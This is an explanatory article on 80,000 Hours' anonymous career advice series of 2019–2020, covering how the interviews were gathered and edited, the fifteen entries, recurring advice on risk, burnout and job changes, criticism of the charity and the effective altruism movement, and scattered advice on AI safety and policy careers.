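# 80,000 Hours' anonymous career advice series

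## What the series was and how it was made

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of working hours in a career, is a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Between October 2019 and June 2020 it published fifteen articles of anonymous answers to questions about work and life. Its staff had collected the answers in interviews with people whose work they admired. The answers cover topics from degree choice and office politics to the charity's own faults, and some contradict its advice at the time.

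In *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Benjamin Todd (2021) wrote that the organisation provides research and support to people switching into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems. In 2020 it did this through web articles, a podcast, a job board, one-to-one advising and headhunting. 80,000 Hours planned to spend at least half of its effort that year on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter one of its "priority paths", the careers it ranked among the most valuable. It also reached a wider audience, and said in a job advertisement that its website had over a million visitors a year and that more than 3,000 people had significantly changed their career plans because of its work.

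Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. They work on problems such as global poverty, factory farming and the risk of catastrophes. Many are longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority. According to the same advertisement, a survey of the movement had found that 80,000 Hours brought in more people than any other single source. The interviewees mostly answered as if members of the movement were listening, so much of the advice assumes a reader who already shares the movement's aims.

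### One reader's list

The series grew out of an April 2019 article by 80,000 Hours, *Career advice I wish I’d been given when I was young*. A reader who wished to stay anonymous, and whose career the staff thought had done a lot of good, had given them a list of advice. The staff published it with permission and added a few editor's notes pointing to their own articles.

The author wrote mainly for people interested in public policy careers. The list advised them to write cold to the thinkers they most admired, practise being nice because Washington works more on social capital than on merit, avoid anything that could slow down a security clearance, and read histories of institutional disasters. Some items did not fit easily with the charity's usual views. The author suspected that effective altruists overemphasised "personal fit" (how well a person suits a job), and the author had settled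 for "tolerable jobs that seem important". The author also thought that reducing existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects, should come first. But the author worried that the movement was focusing too heavily on artificial intelligence when biological accidents, nuclear war and cyber attacks on infrastructure also needed people.

Readers liked the article, and the staff decided to do a second round with more people. On the page that collects the series, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, they gave two reasons. The first was that successful people often have views they would rather not put their names to, for instance because readers might mistake a personal opinion for their organisation's official position. The second was that the staff wanted to show a range of opinions, since reasonable people disagree about many of these questions.

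Only the first of these aims requires anonymity. People can disagree publicly under their own names, and readers learn more from a disagreement when they know who is on each side. The anonymous format therefore served the first aim well but made the second harder to achieve.

### From interview to article

The staff of 80,000 Hours chose interviewees whose work they admired. Many, though not all, shared the charity's view of the importance of the long-term future, and some worked on problems it considered particularly important. This was a reasonable way to find people worth listening to, but they were not a representative sample, so agreement among them may reflect the staff's taste. Their criticism of the charity is harder to discount, because they had less reason than a hostile outsider to find fault with it.

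The interviews were spoken, and the contributors usually had not prepared. It shows. In entry 15, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* (2020), one contributor argues that nobody should feel guilty about wanting a child, then breaks off ("Man, it's complicated though") on noticing that they themselves do not plan to have children, for the sake of their work, although part of them deeply wants to. A written essay would probably have lost that moment. The price is that many answers are first thoughts, which nobody had checked against evidence or tried out on a sceptical colleague. (The later round on AI jobs took its answers in writing.)

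Staff members then transcribed the recordings. They sometimes altered the tone or word choice, then checked the changes with the speaker. In the first entry, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* (2019), for example, the quotation at the top calls giving general career advice "a nightmare", but the same sentence further down contains an expletive. Because of these edits, readers cannot safely use the wording to tell speakers apart or judge how strongly someone felt. The staff published only excerpts and did not explain how they chose them or how much they left out.

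80,000 Hours then sorted the answers into articles, each with a question at the top and the answers below it under short headings. Entry 1 has 28 of these headings. Some answers run to several hundred words and others to a single sentence. The headings are a rough guide at best. Under "Be irrationally optimistic", for example, a contributor recommends "delusional optimism" about one's chances, but the same heading also covers tips on cover letters, reading outside one's field and having ideas ready for meetings. Entry 4, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2019), also has three short passages under "Do a quantitative undergrad", apparently from three speakers, with nothing to mark where one stops and the next begins.

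Every article opened with a notice that the quotations did not represent the charity's views and in some cases contradicted them. Further down, the staff added that team members disagreed with some of the advice, "sometimes very strongly", and that readers should not put much weight on any single piece of it. They did not mark which pieces they disagreed with, so readers who wanted to know had to compare the answers with the charity's other articles.

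### The fifteen entries

The months below are those under which 80,000 Hours filed the articles in its archive. Some of the questions appear here in shortened form.

| Entry | Month | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | October 2019 | What is good career advice you wouldn't put your name to? |
| 2 | October 2019 | How have you seen talented people fail in their work? |
| 3 | November 2019 | What do people most overrate in their career? |
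| 4 | November 2019 | What would you do differently if you were 18 again? (and three more) |
| 5 | November 2019 | How risk-averse should talented young people be? |
| 6 | December 2019 | What bad habits do people trying to improve the world have? |
| 7 | December 2019 | What mistakes do people make when deciding what work to do? |
| 8 | January 2020 | Which way to be successful do people not discuss enough? |
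| 9 | February 2020 | How honest and candid should high-profile people be? |
| 10 | February 2020 | What is some underrated general life advice? |
| 11 | February 2020 | Should effective altruism grow faster or slower, and be broader or narrower? |
| 12 | February 2020 | What are the biggest flaws of 80,000 Hours? |
| 13 | March 2020 | What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community? |
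| 14 | April 2020 | How should the community think about diversity? |
| 15 | June 2020 | Are there myths you feel obliged to support publicly? (and five more) |

*80,000 Hours is compiling anonymous advice from people whose work we respect* (80000_Hours, 2019) announced the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion board, on 27 November 2019. The post lists entry 6, but its title mentions only four entries. Somebody probably lengthened the list later, so the date of entry 6 is slightly doubtful.

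The charity counted 23 questions. Thirteen entries have one question each (counting entry 11's double question as one). Entry 4 has four, about starting again at 18, people's biggest career mistakes, their most important career decision and the most important thing they had changed their minds about. Entry 15 has six, five of which are about the worst advice people commonly give, philosophical views people would hesitate to state, the flaws of academia, having children, and how the EA community might cease to exist within 20 years.

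The staff hoped to show that contributors disagreed, and examples are easy to find. When asked in entry 4 how they would spend university if they could do it again, one contributor said they would take easy classes, get excellent grades, graduate in three years instead of four and put their effort into running a student group. Another would study mathematics, physics and computer science, because these subjects build on each other and most other things are easier to learn on the job. A contributor to entry 1 would let grades slip in non-essential subjects to work on large projects. Each of these approaches could be right for different students.

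80,000 Hours released the last entry on 5 June 2020, along with a podcast episode of highlights, *What anonymous contributors think about important life and career questions* (2020). The episode contains a few answers to each of 10 of the series' 23 questions.

### Reading answers that have no names

The collection page describes the contributors only as "a larger number of people" than the single author of April 2019, and neither the November announcement nor the closing summary the following June gives a figure. The staff also did not use labels such as "Contributor A" to connect one person's replies across the entries, so a point that appears five times may come from five people or from only one.

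In entry 1, somebody recommends a PhD in the UK over one in the US because it is much shorter, and under a different heading there is a warning that American PhDs take around six years. In entry 4, somebody lists having done a PhD in the US as a probable mistake. Readers can't tell whether these remarks come from three people who reached the same view separately, which would be decent evidence for it, or from one person, which would make them an anecdote. When 80,000 Hours (2020) listed recurring themes at the end, the staff could have checked who had said what, but they did not report how many people had raised each theme.

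On 18 June, 80000_Hours (2020) posted a summary of the series to the Forum, titled *What 80,000 Hours learned by interviewing people we respect 'anonymously'*. In a comment, Jamie Harris asked whether the series had changed the staff's own views much. Harris also found it hard to know how much weight to give the advice without some background on the speaker, such as the problem they worked on, their organisation, their type of role and how involved they were in effective altruism.

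The objection is a good one, and a remark in entry 15 strengthens it. A contributor there admits to talking up their own field in public, since they could hardly tell colleagues that its work was only "kind of valuable". Readers can allow for that habit only if they know the contributor's field, and only some answers reveal it, for example by mentioning hiring people or taking an academic job. The April 2019 list had much less of this problem. Its author was just as anonymous, but all the advice came from one person, and readers could tell something about that person's circumstances. The author wrote about working in policy, mentioned having been able to take unpaid projects, and pointed out that people without financial backing would find this harder.

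Ozzie Gooen, commenting in December 2020, thought the answers might fall into two clusters. In one, people did not feel elite and were frustrated that the movement was not more accommodating. In the other, people were very worried that the movement was too friendly and not "properly disagreeable where it matters". Gooen admitted to having no good sense of exactly what the clusters were.

Individual answers do fit such a cluster. A contributor in entry 4 would make a student group "pretty exclusive", and considered making it deliberately inaccessible to beginners. In entry 15, one contributor guesses that the community might end through a gradual decline in the quality of the people it attracts, while another sees its lack of diversity as the big risk. But these opinions form a cluster only if people who hold one of them tend to hold the others too. The published answers can't be used to test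 this, because they don't show whether the person who wants an exclusive student group also wants the movement to grow slowly. Labels linking each contributor's answers would have helped, but the more answers a reader can tie to one person, the easier it is to identify that person, especially in a community where many people know each other.

The contributors give the best case for accepting that loss. In entry 9, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* of February 2020, the interviewers asked how candid prominent people should be. Nearly everyone favoured honesty, often for practical reasons. One contributor had watched people in big companies scheme as though they were in *Game of Thrones*, and found two years later that the schemers had got nowhere while honest people had become trusted. Another had seen advocates repeat an exaggeration to donors for so long that they believed it.

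Several contributors nevertheless distinguished lying from keeping quiet. One knew many people who had been seriously harmed for making controversial public statements, even fairly considered ones, on subjects such as animal rights, feminism and religion. Some had received threats, so the contributor could not advise prominent people to be open about everything they believed. Another contributor to entry 9 called openness a form of altruism, because people who have not yet succeeded need to hear how others really did it, but those who tell the story honestly may have to admit something awkward or support an unpopular position. Anonymity lets readers hear the story without exposing the teller to those consequences.

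Plenty of the advice in entry 1 is harmless, such as sorting out minor health problems at university or considering a quantitative degree, even though the interviewers asked outright for things people would not want to sign. Other answers would be awkward to give under one's own name. One contributor recommends studying a person's work in order to flatter them more precisely. Another admits to having somewhat neglected a day job to build skills on something more important, without feeling too guilty about it. In entry 15, a contributor reports feeling pressure to call climate change an important global catastrophic risk, despite believing that longtermists have little reason to prioritise it, and disputes the point in public much less vigorously than they think they should. The contributor also claims that many more people think this privately than say it. They can vouch for their own reticence,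 but readers cannot know how many colleagues they had in mind.

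## Recurring career advice and criticism of 80,000 Hours

When 80,000 Hours staff summed up the series in June 2020, their first lesson was that they needed to be careful when giving advice. They quoted a contributor to the first entry, *What's good career advice you wouldn't want to have your name on?*, and linked to six answers on the same theme. The contributor had once worked incredibly hard without any holiday and had later taken three weeks off. They thought both decisions were exactly right, so no fixed rule about holidays would have suited them both times. When they worked without a holiday, they were not burned out, the work was at a crucial point and nobody else would have done it. They realised how burned out they had since become only when they began taking time off.

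As a partial remedy, a contributor to 80,000 Hours suggests in entry 10 asking which way you usually err (too cautious or too rash, overconfident or underconfident) and discounting advice that pushes you further that way. This helps people who know themselves well. But the contributor who wrote about holidays noticed their burnout only after resting, so the method may fail when people need it most.

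### Twelve themes

The staff also listed twelve recurring points. Contributors thought that people neglect their mental health, think too little about their life as a whole, and should try harder to find work they enjoy. They also thought that people care too much about status and put too much weight on the charity's priority paths, that talented people should usually embrace risk, and that quantitative degrees are often better. Other points were that a bad hire can be the biggest mistake of a career, and that people fuss too much over personal decisions such as whether to be vegan. The remaining points were about the EA community, which contributors thought suffers from groupthink, should get its culture right before it expands, and should take diversity seriously.

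Entry 2 includes answers on burnout. One contributor had watched colleagues ignore friends who begged them to slow down, then one day stop coming to work. This contributor attributed "maybe more than half" of the avoidable waste of talent they had seen to people sprinting when they could have kept jogging. Another described a spiral in which anxious people avoid their work, so their performance really does suffer. That contributor now clears their inbox as soon as they notice they are avoiding it, but warns that this doesn't work for everybody.

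Some of the other advice sounds likely to cause burnout. In entry 7, a contributor to 80,000 Hours estimates that becoming world-class takes 30 to 80 good hours a week, for 45 to 50 weeks a year, for at least five years and often ten to twenty. That is 6,750 hours at the low end and 80,000 at the high end. The contributor agrees with people who worry about burnout that few could keep this up without naturally liking the work, and therefore advises people to choose work they like.

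A contributor to entry 2 attributes "a good 70%" of their success to luck. Nobody could measure this, but if the figure is even roughly right, it gives reason to doubt the advice throughout the series, because the staff picked people whose careers had gone well, and lucky people can easily mistake their habits for the cause of their success. Another contributor to the same entry had known very talented people who failed because nobody around them could explain how to choose a university or advance in a field.

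### When to leave a job

The staff's summary paired two answers about changing jobs to show how far the contributors disagreed. A contributor to entry 2 says that people in effective altruism are too "jumpy", because they underestimate the downsides of switching and overestimate the benefits, and that they should take a job expecting to do it for several years. The contributor to entry 7 says that people should start asking whether something else would suit them better as soon as they begin a job. In this contributor's view, they should perhaps stay six months so that the employer has not entirely wasted its time training them, and they should leave if after a year they dislike the work or are not suited to it.

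The advice to stay in a job and the advice to leave are mostly compatible because they apply to different situations. The first is for somebody who is "not hating" a job that is going pretty well when a new opportunity turns up, and the second is for somebody who is unhappy or bad at the work.

The harder case is somebody who is mediocre after a year. The contributor to entry 2 knows people who weren't that good when they started but stuck with it and became excellent years later. Under a one-year rule, some of them would have left too soon. The two contributors also disagree about which mistake is more common. One sees people leaving too readily, while the other sees a taboo against leaving quickly, though they may have had different people in mind. In a third answer, also in entry 2, a contributor advises junior researchers who change topic every six months to specialise for at least three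 years. This contributor also moved between fields for many years, and thinks new fields feel more fun and more important than they are. Researchers who choose their own topics can switch far more easily than most employees can.

The charity later partly favoured staying. The 80k After Hours podcast episode *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (2023) includes constantly considering other career options among the mistakes.

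One contributor to entry 12 thinks that 80,000 Hours misjudged the length of a typical job. The contributor says the staff saw that young people had been in their current jobs for four years on average, and took this to be how long they stay. But if everybody stayed for 40 years, people polled would on average be 20 years in, so the contributor doubles four and gets eight. Doubling works only if all jobs last equally long. If half of all jobs last one year and half last nine, the average job lasts five years. At any moment, though, nine workers in ten are in a nine-year job, and the average worker has been in post for 4.1 years. Doubling that gives 8.2, which is much further from five than 4.1 is.

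### A one-in-twenty chance

Entry 5 asks how risk-averse talented young people should be. One contributor compares a job that does a bit of good with one that has a one-in-twenty chance of a huge impact and is otherwise a waste of time. The contributor admits that the gamble doesn't appeal to them either, and so expects too few people to take it.

If the safe job does one unit of good, the gamble, with its 5% chance of success, matches it on average when success is worth 20 units. If success is worth 100, the gamble does five times as much good on average, although anyone who takes it will still probably achieve nothing. Twenty people taking separate gambles of this kind can expect one success between them on average, worth 100 units, compared with 20 units from safe jobs. The chance of achieving nothing falls from 95% for one person to about 36% for a group of twenty (0.95 multiplied by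 itself twenty times) and below 5% for a group of sixty.

This works only if the gambles are independent. If all twenty people rely on the same assumption, they all fail if it is wrong, and the chance of getting nothing stays at 95% however many people join in.

The contributor borrows an explanation for people's caution from economics. If happiness rises with the logarithm of wealth, each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of happiness. That person would be indifferent between $50,000 for certain and a coin toss for either $20,000 or $125,000, even though the coin toss pays $72,500 on average. This caution is sensible for the individual but leaves society as a whole with too little risk-taking. The contributor thinks esteem works similarly, because the movement already makes people feel valued for doing a bit of good.

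Other contributors to entry 5 considered what happens to the nineteen who fail. One said that people do far better work when they have savings and health insurance, and that risky careers are frightening for working-class people with nothing to fall back on. Another would make exceptions for people with poor health or a family to support. A third advised anyone who is talented but not exceptional to have a backup job they know they can get, even one in an Amazon warehouse. In entry 14, a contributor called being able to take career risks "a privileged thing".

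None of this refutes the arithmetic, which leaves out the harm to the person who fails, but it does affect who should bear the losses. If the movement gains when twenty people gamble, it can afford to look after the nineteen who lose. The contributor who raised health insurance wanted the community to try to make sure that everyone is okay. Entry 5 also warns that people who grew up poor and have since become secure may stay as careful as they once needed to be, like a decent programmer from Harvard who still worries about making ends meet.

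Law or business school is one suggested safety net, mainly for Americans. A contributor had seen graduates spend two years on a failed start-up, or on nothing much, and then get into a top school, where nobody minded. But a contributor to entry 1 is "generally down on" both for anyone who isn't sure they need the degree, because students spend two or three years waiting when they could be trying things out.

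### Skills first, or direct work first

In entry 3, contributors to 80,000 Hours gave opposite advice about whether to start with career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let a person do more good later) or direct work (a job that tackles a chosen problem itself). One thinks it is an "enormous mistake" for people early in their careers to choose a job based on its impact in the first year. The most successful people this contributor knows often took five to twenty years to become much use at all, and then did things nobody else could do. Another says most people should go straight into direct work after college. This contributor has seen people arrive from the private sector with experience that didn't help, and thinks people too often follow a conventional path and then justify it as career capital.

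The contributors also disagreed about consulting. One contributor to entry 3 believed that it makes people worse thinkers, more concerned with style than substance. A contributor to entry 1 thought it a "pretty decent" way to pick up general skills, though only as a fallback after start-ups and jobs with unusual responsibility. Elsewhere in entry 1, a contributor advised beginners to take the most impressive job they can get, meaning one that would impress a sharp person who understood the work, whatever the company's name. This contributor defended career capital but put little weight on prestige, which is much of what critics of career capital object to.

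The remaining disagreement is about whether to build skills before starting direct work. A contributor to entry 2 had watched lawyers put off doing good until they were established. They planned to take cases for free, found that they couldn't, and donated a little instead, then gave up even that once they had children and expensive city lives. Some were stuck within five years of law school. Building skills first carries this risk, but people who go straight into direct work risk never becoming very good at it.

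Another contributor to entry 2 compared people who took the job they calculated would do the most good with people who tried many things and focused on becoming capable and respected. The second group seemed to do a lot better. But the contributor did not know how the groups would have done if they had swapped strategies, and the same caveat applies to almost every success story in the series.

### Complaints about the charity

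Concerns about priority paths come largely from people who like them. A contributor to entry 3, who is "really pro" the paths, compares them to careers in finance, law and accounting that undergraduates choose because their mothers would be proud. People who enter a priority path get respect from the community and plenty of advice, and have less to work out alone. The contributor fears that some therefore join when they would do better elsewhere, and that people overestimate the evidence behind the rankings. For instance, new regulation might stop progress in synthetic biology and leave people who had moved into the field with little to do. Others in the movement might then wish that some of them had stayed in areas where they had a real advantage.

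A contributor to 80,000 Hours says in entry 15 that they would choose the priority path if two opportunities looked equally good. But they think people who take a job because it is on the list of priority paths, despite expecting to be bad at it or dislike it, are usually making a mistake. A part-time contractor for the charity writes in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* that a path may be missing from the recommendations simply because nobody has examined it.

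80,000 Hours asked directly about its own flaws in entry 12. One contributor thought its advice was generally good but worried that people take it "as gospel", because it was nearly the only source of career advice for the movement. Another thought the staff wrote as though everyone would read the whole article and any later correction, when most people remember only something like the headline. If so, adding caveats won't do much to stop readers from treating the advice as gospel.

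Several complaints concern who the advice is for. One contributor knows competent people who donate a lot and take part in the movement's discussions, yet feel 80,000 Hours has no advice for them. This contributor would like the movement to value flight attendants and police officers who give money and think about its ideas in their spare time. Others say the site does not suit people from poor backgrounds, and that it should do more for those who care mainly about global poverty or farm animals.

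One contributor objects to the impression that there are "like 10 legitimate career paths" when there are dozens. They would rather start from a problem and ask who is needed to solve it, including managers, writers and people in government as well as researchers. 80,000 Hours also has little reason to study a career that only three people could enter, so its rankings may never include the best job for a particular reader.

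Another contributor says that 80,000 Hours pushes people into direct roles too early, and worries about sending many people after jobs that don't exist. The blog post *The career and the community* (2019) had already described talented recent graduates who heard that direct work was short of talent, could not find jobs in it, and became disillusioned with the movement.

One person in entry 12 had almost the opposite complaint, that the charity was not ambitious enough about reaching future leaders. They proposed ten full-time staff, each organising ten of the most influential American campuses, with volunteers giving 10 to 15 hours a week, so that the next generation of politicians and philanthropists would know the movement's ideas and what to say if they found themselves on a yacht with a billionaire. This proposal is compatible with part of the complaint about elitism. The contributor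 who spoke up for flight attendants said it would be "valid" for the charity to work almost entirely out of public view with elite people. They objected to a public website that left ordinary readers believing they had nothing to offer.

### The charity's reply

80,000 Hours had already answered much of this. Before the series began, Forum user lexande argued in *Towards Better EA Career Advice* that the site was vague about what it takes to get particular jobs, offered almost no concrete back-up plans, and contained contradictory pages. Lexande also said it had left many of their friends feeling "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless".

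In its reply, the charity said it could either give broad advice to a large share of graduates or find people for the scarcest roles in the problems it considered most pressing. It had chosen the second, narrower job because nobody else was doing it and because a few career changes in crucial areas were easier to bring about and track than many small ones. It did not have the staff to do both well, and people well placed to enter priority paths were also telling it that its advice was too simplistic.

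The staff conceded some points of detail. The career guide recommended broad, flexible skills, while the 2017 annual report favoured narrow ones, and the staff apologised for not flagging the change. They had removed most links to a career quiz that steered people of any nationality towards the British civil service. They deeply regretted demoralising readers, but disputed another commenter's claim that this happened to "a huge fraction" of newcomers, since other people had said the site made them more motivated.

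80,000 Hours set out in 2020 whom it did and did not serve, and invited other groups to help people over 35, people under 20 and those working on global health or factory farming, among others. In the comments, a staff member agreed that the charity had sometimes presented its advice as more general than it was. Its core audience was people with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path. Those at the bottom of that range face the same gamble as in entry 5, with a 95% chance of failure. The charity's reply is a fair defence of specialising, but it is weaker on lexande's point about back-up plans, because many readers within the target audience will need one too.

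### Groupthink and scandal

Some contributors thought readers were as much to blame as the charity. In entry 13, *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?*, a contributor had noticed that when one respected member changes their mind, many others quickly follow. Deferring to clever people who share your values makes some sense, but this contributor learns more from ten people with strong views of their own than from ten people adjusting to each other. In entry 14, a contributor complained that everyone in the movement reads "the same four blogs", and suggested a compromise in which people would defer less about what to believe but still consult others before acting, so that nobody goes ahead on their own judgment alone.

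Another contributor to entry 14 was less troubled, saying that a group people join because of their beliefs will naturally agree about a lot and can test its ideas by arguing with outsiders. That is reasonable as long as members do argue with outsiders, but a contributor to entry 13 worried that the movement was becoming a bubble.

In entry 11, on growth, one contributor wanted to fix the culture first. They imagined a community that would be delighted by a schoolteacher who gives away 10% of their income. At present, they said, people outside a handful of organisations can feel worthless. The answers on diversity in entry 14 include more concrete examples of the problem. One contributor had several times come very close to walking out of a room where nobody else belonged to their group. Strangers at the movement's events had also asked them what they were doing there, once when they were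 a speaker.

In the same entry, the author's "number one pick" for how the movement might end was that social justice activists would come to see it as toxic. In entry 15, the interviewers asked contributors to guess why the community might no longer exist in 20 years, assuming no global disaster had occurred. One person's first guess was a "really damaging scandal" that would make open association with it too risky for almost everyone, though they thought it would survive in private. Others guessed that its causes would split apart, that its ideas would become mainstream, or that its members would lose motivation.

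The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Many people distanced themselves from the movement, but it did not disappear. The guess in entry 15 was therefore a good one about the kind of danger, but so far it has been too pessimistic about the result. Contributors were answering a question that assumed the community had already gone, so the guess was not a forecast that a scandal was likely.

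Two remarks in entry 13 come closer to what happened. One contributor warned that people persuaded by longtermism had few good places to donate, and that so much money waiting to be donated "creates conditions for frauds". Another criticised Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of the movement's work, for keeping nearly all its investments in Facebook, which left much of that funding dependent on one company. The first contributor was thinking of dishonest people asking for donations, and the second of Facebook shares losing value. Neither suggested that a major donor might commit fraud.

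## Advice on AI safety and policy work

Advice on AI is scattered across the series because contributors brought the subject up themselves while talking about degrees, bad habits, risk and the movement's flaws. None of the fifteen entries is about AI, and none of the 23 questions mentions it. Most of the advice concerns AI safety research, which looks for technical ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and AI policy, which deals with what governments and companies should do about the technology.

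### Training for research

In entry 3, *What's the thing people most overrate in their career?*, a contributor says that attempting AI safety research during a PhD is "really overrated". They advise people to get a really good PhD in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and do safety research afterwards. Many people had also told them that a computer science PhD in another area is poor preparation. The contributor thinks people often try to be useful before they have laid the foundations, but admits that others never stop laying them.

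The same contributor says that anyone who can't get a really good machine learning PhD probably can't do safety research that "makes the AI community look good". They allow a possible exception for unconventional work like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its mathematical approach. Failing to get into a good programme is weaker evidence of inability than this suggests. In entry 4, *If you were 18 again, what would you do differently*, a contributor regrets being too frugal to pay for tutoring at college, because they think tutoring can decide whether someone gets into a good PhD programme or a great one.

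The contributor who warned about six-year American PhDs in entry 1 thought people interested in a fast-moving field should consider carefully what those years are worth. The contributor didn't name a field, but AI fits the description. A student who started in autumn 2019, when the entry came out, would have finished around autumn 2025. In that time, AI went from GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, to chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. A three-year British PhD started at the same time would have ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

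The advice in entry 4 for people starting university is to study something quantitative. Someone interested in AI would study mathematics or computer science, then work directly on the questions they thought relevant. Another passage under the same heading recommends a quantitative subject such as economics to prepare for AI policy. This won't suit everyone. One contributor to the entry spent too long "trying to be technical" before finding they were much better with words than with maths.

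### Excellence or relevance

In entry 7, a contributor to 80,000 Hours estimated that becoming world-class takes at least five years of hard work, and often ten to twenty. This was partly a point about AI. If someone could be either an "okay" AI safety researcher or "truly world-class" at a job that matters less in itself, the contributor would probably choose the other job, even if safety research is the best thing to work on.

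One contributor argued that people at the top of a field have rare skills and know other impressive people, so OpenAI, DeepMind or a government may want their help. The contributor had seen this happen, and thought an okay safety researcher would never get the same opportunities. They also thought the best way to interest outstanding people in the movement's work is often to be friends with them.

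This comparison assumes that the person will reach the top, but a student can only choose to try, and the contributor stresses that people underestimate how hard it is to succeed. Suppose an okay safety researcher does one unit of good, and someone who aims for the top of another field has a one-in-ten chance of getting there. If those who fall short do no good, world-class success must be worth more than ten units to justify the attempt. If they still do half a unit each, perhaps because an AI organisation can use their skills anyway, the figure drops to 5.5. The choice of field therefore matters a great deal, because an AI organisation can use a very good manager who never becomes world-class, but not a very good oboist.

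The plan is also slow. Someone who began in December 2019, when entry 7 came out, would become world-class in late 2024 at the earliest, or in late 2039 if it took twenty years. By then, other people may already have made the most important decisions about AI.

A contributor to entry 1 gives a reason to specialise in the problem itself. They believe serious impact on any subject nearly always comes from people who are obsessed with it and have spent at least 1,000 hours on it, or more if the subject is crowded. Few people worked on AI safety in 2019, so a newcomer could probably have neared the front of the field in far fewer than the 6,750 hours at the low end of entry 7's range. By the same rule, someone who excels in another field would need to spend a lot of time on AI before achieving much there.

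Other answers make excellence outside research look more attractive. In entry 12, the contributor who wanted to start from problems instead of careers used AI as the example, asking what "the project of causing AI to be built safely and then deployed well" needs. Besides managers, communicators and government staff, they named information security specialists, people who know industry well, and perhaps alliances with other countries. In entry 8, a contributor said that a few years earlier people had not foreseen how much the movement would need security, communications, operations and management skills. The movement will probably fail to predict its next needs too, which is a good reason for some people to learn things that nobody is asking for yet.

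The contributor to entry 12 still thinks anyone who can plausibly do technical safety research well should do it. This contributor could therefore disagree with entry 7 only about people who would be okay at it, and many students can't tell whether they would be good or just okay until they have tried.

### How sure to be about AI

Much of this advice depends on when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. In *What bad habits do you see among people* (entry 6), a contributor complained that people in effective altruism trust each other far too much on both questions. The contributor thought a small number of people had "kind of made up" most of the claims about AI timelines (how soon AI will reach some level of ability) and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and that hardly anybody had checked them. The contributor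 expected people in the movement to change their minds a lot, and thought they might do better to build general abilities and keep their options open.

When asked in entry 4 what they had changed their mind about, one contributor said they had read widely and "very slowly" come to think AI was really important, because the people arguing otherwise weren't making a strong enough case. They did not say which arguments had persuaded them, so readers can't check the reasoning.

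A contributor to entry 3 worried that the movement was focusing on the wrong technology. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, was behind most of the AI progress of the 2010s. The contributor would be "very unsurprised" if it proved too narrow or too brittle to determine the future of humanity, even if AI in general turned out to be incredibly important. In that case, the movement would have gained little from the considerable effort it put into placing AI safety researchers. The contributor was not claiming that this was particularly likely, but gave it as one way a priority path could stop looking good within ten years.

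Seven years later, the doubt looks much weaker. The leading AI models are still deep neural networks, and they can do far more than those of 2019. The think tank CSET (2026) lists the first reported AI-orchestrated hacking campaign, which Chinese hackers carried out with tools from the AI company Anthropic, among the major AI news of 2025. It also says AI insiders increasingly discuss automating AI research.

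People who went into AI safety in 2019 picked the right technology to worry about, although none of this proves that deep learning will determine humanity's future. Their research could still fail to make the systems safer.

The same progress complicates the advice in entry 6. People who trusted colleagues with short timelines have so far been closer to the truth than those who expected deep learning to stall. They were partly lucky, because they would have trusted the same colleagues just as readily had those colleagues been wrong. But keeping one's options open is also less valuable when there is less time to use them, so anyone who takes that advice is also relying, knowingly or not, on a view about timelines.

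In entry 11, 80,000 Hours' *Should the effective altruism community grow faster or slower?* (2020), a contributor describes the same problem for the movement as a whole. The contributor argues that if powerful AI is coming soon, the movement probably shouldn't try to recruit the general public, partly because that would compete with more urgent work. It would also be rather deceptive, because leaders who were working as hard as they could in the belief that AI was close would be unlikely to tell the public that they expected the world as we know it to be gone in ten years.

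If powerful AI is far off, the movement should recruit widely, because movements that don't pass their ideas and expertise on to younger people tend to disappear. The contributor thought uncertainty had left the movement ambivalent, which was bad in some ways but might be better than committing to either course.

Two other contributors argue that some people should work outside AI. One, in entry 7, says it would be "a pretty big mistake" if everyone worked on it, because other fields need people and a community is intellectually healthier when its members don't all work on the same problem. The other, in entry 13, says that short timelines do not weaken the case for helping people alive today. If anything, they say, saving a life matters more if that person then lives to see "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the world.

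### DeepMind, OpenAI and CSET

A contributor to entry 1 names five great places to work early in a career: the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, the policy institute CSET, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. People there learn a lot about AI or effective altruism and build career capital. The contributor makes an exception for people who are pretty sure they want to be academic AI researchers, and tells them to "go for it". The contributor doesn't discuss whether people at DeepMind and OpenAI might be speeding up a dangerous technology, which became the subject of the later written round.

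The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019. A contributor to entry 13 thought this "was not a good idea", given all the other ways to reduce global catastrophic risks, because CSET was not even focused on transformative AI, "let alone AGI". Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

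Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the grant on its page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice when they did. It also thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse.

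The page also lists several doubts. It might be too early for anyone to give useful advice on advanced AI, and CSET might prompt governments to regulate AI prematurely. Open Philanthropy also said it would need to reconsider its support if CSET's director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, left for a White House job in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. With an $8 million grant from January 2021, the total came to about $102 million.

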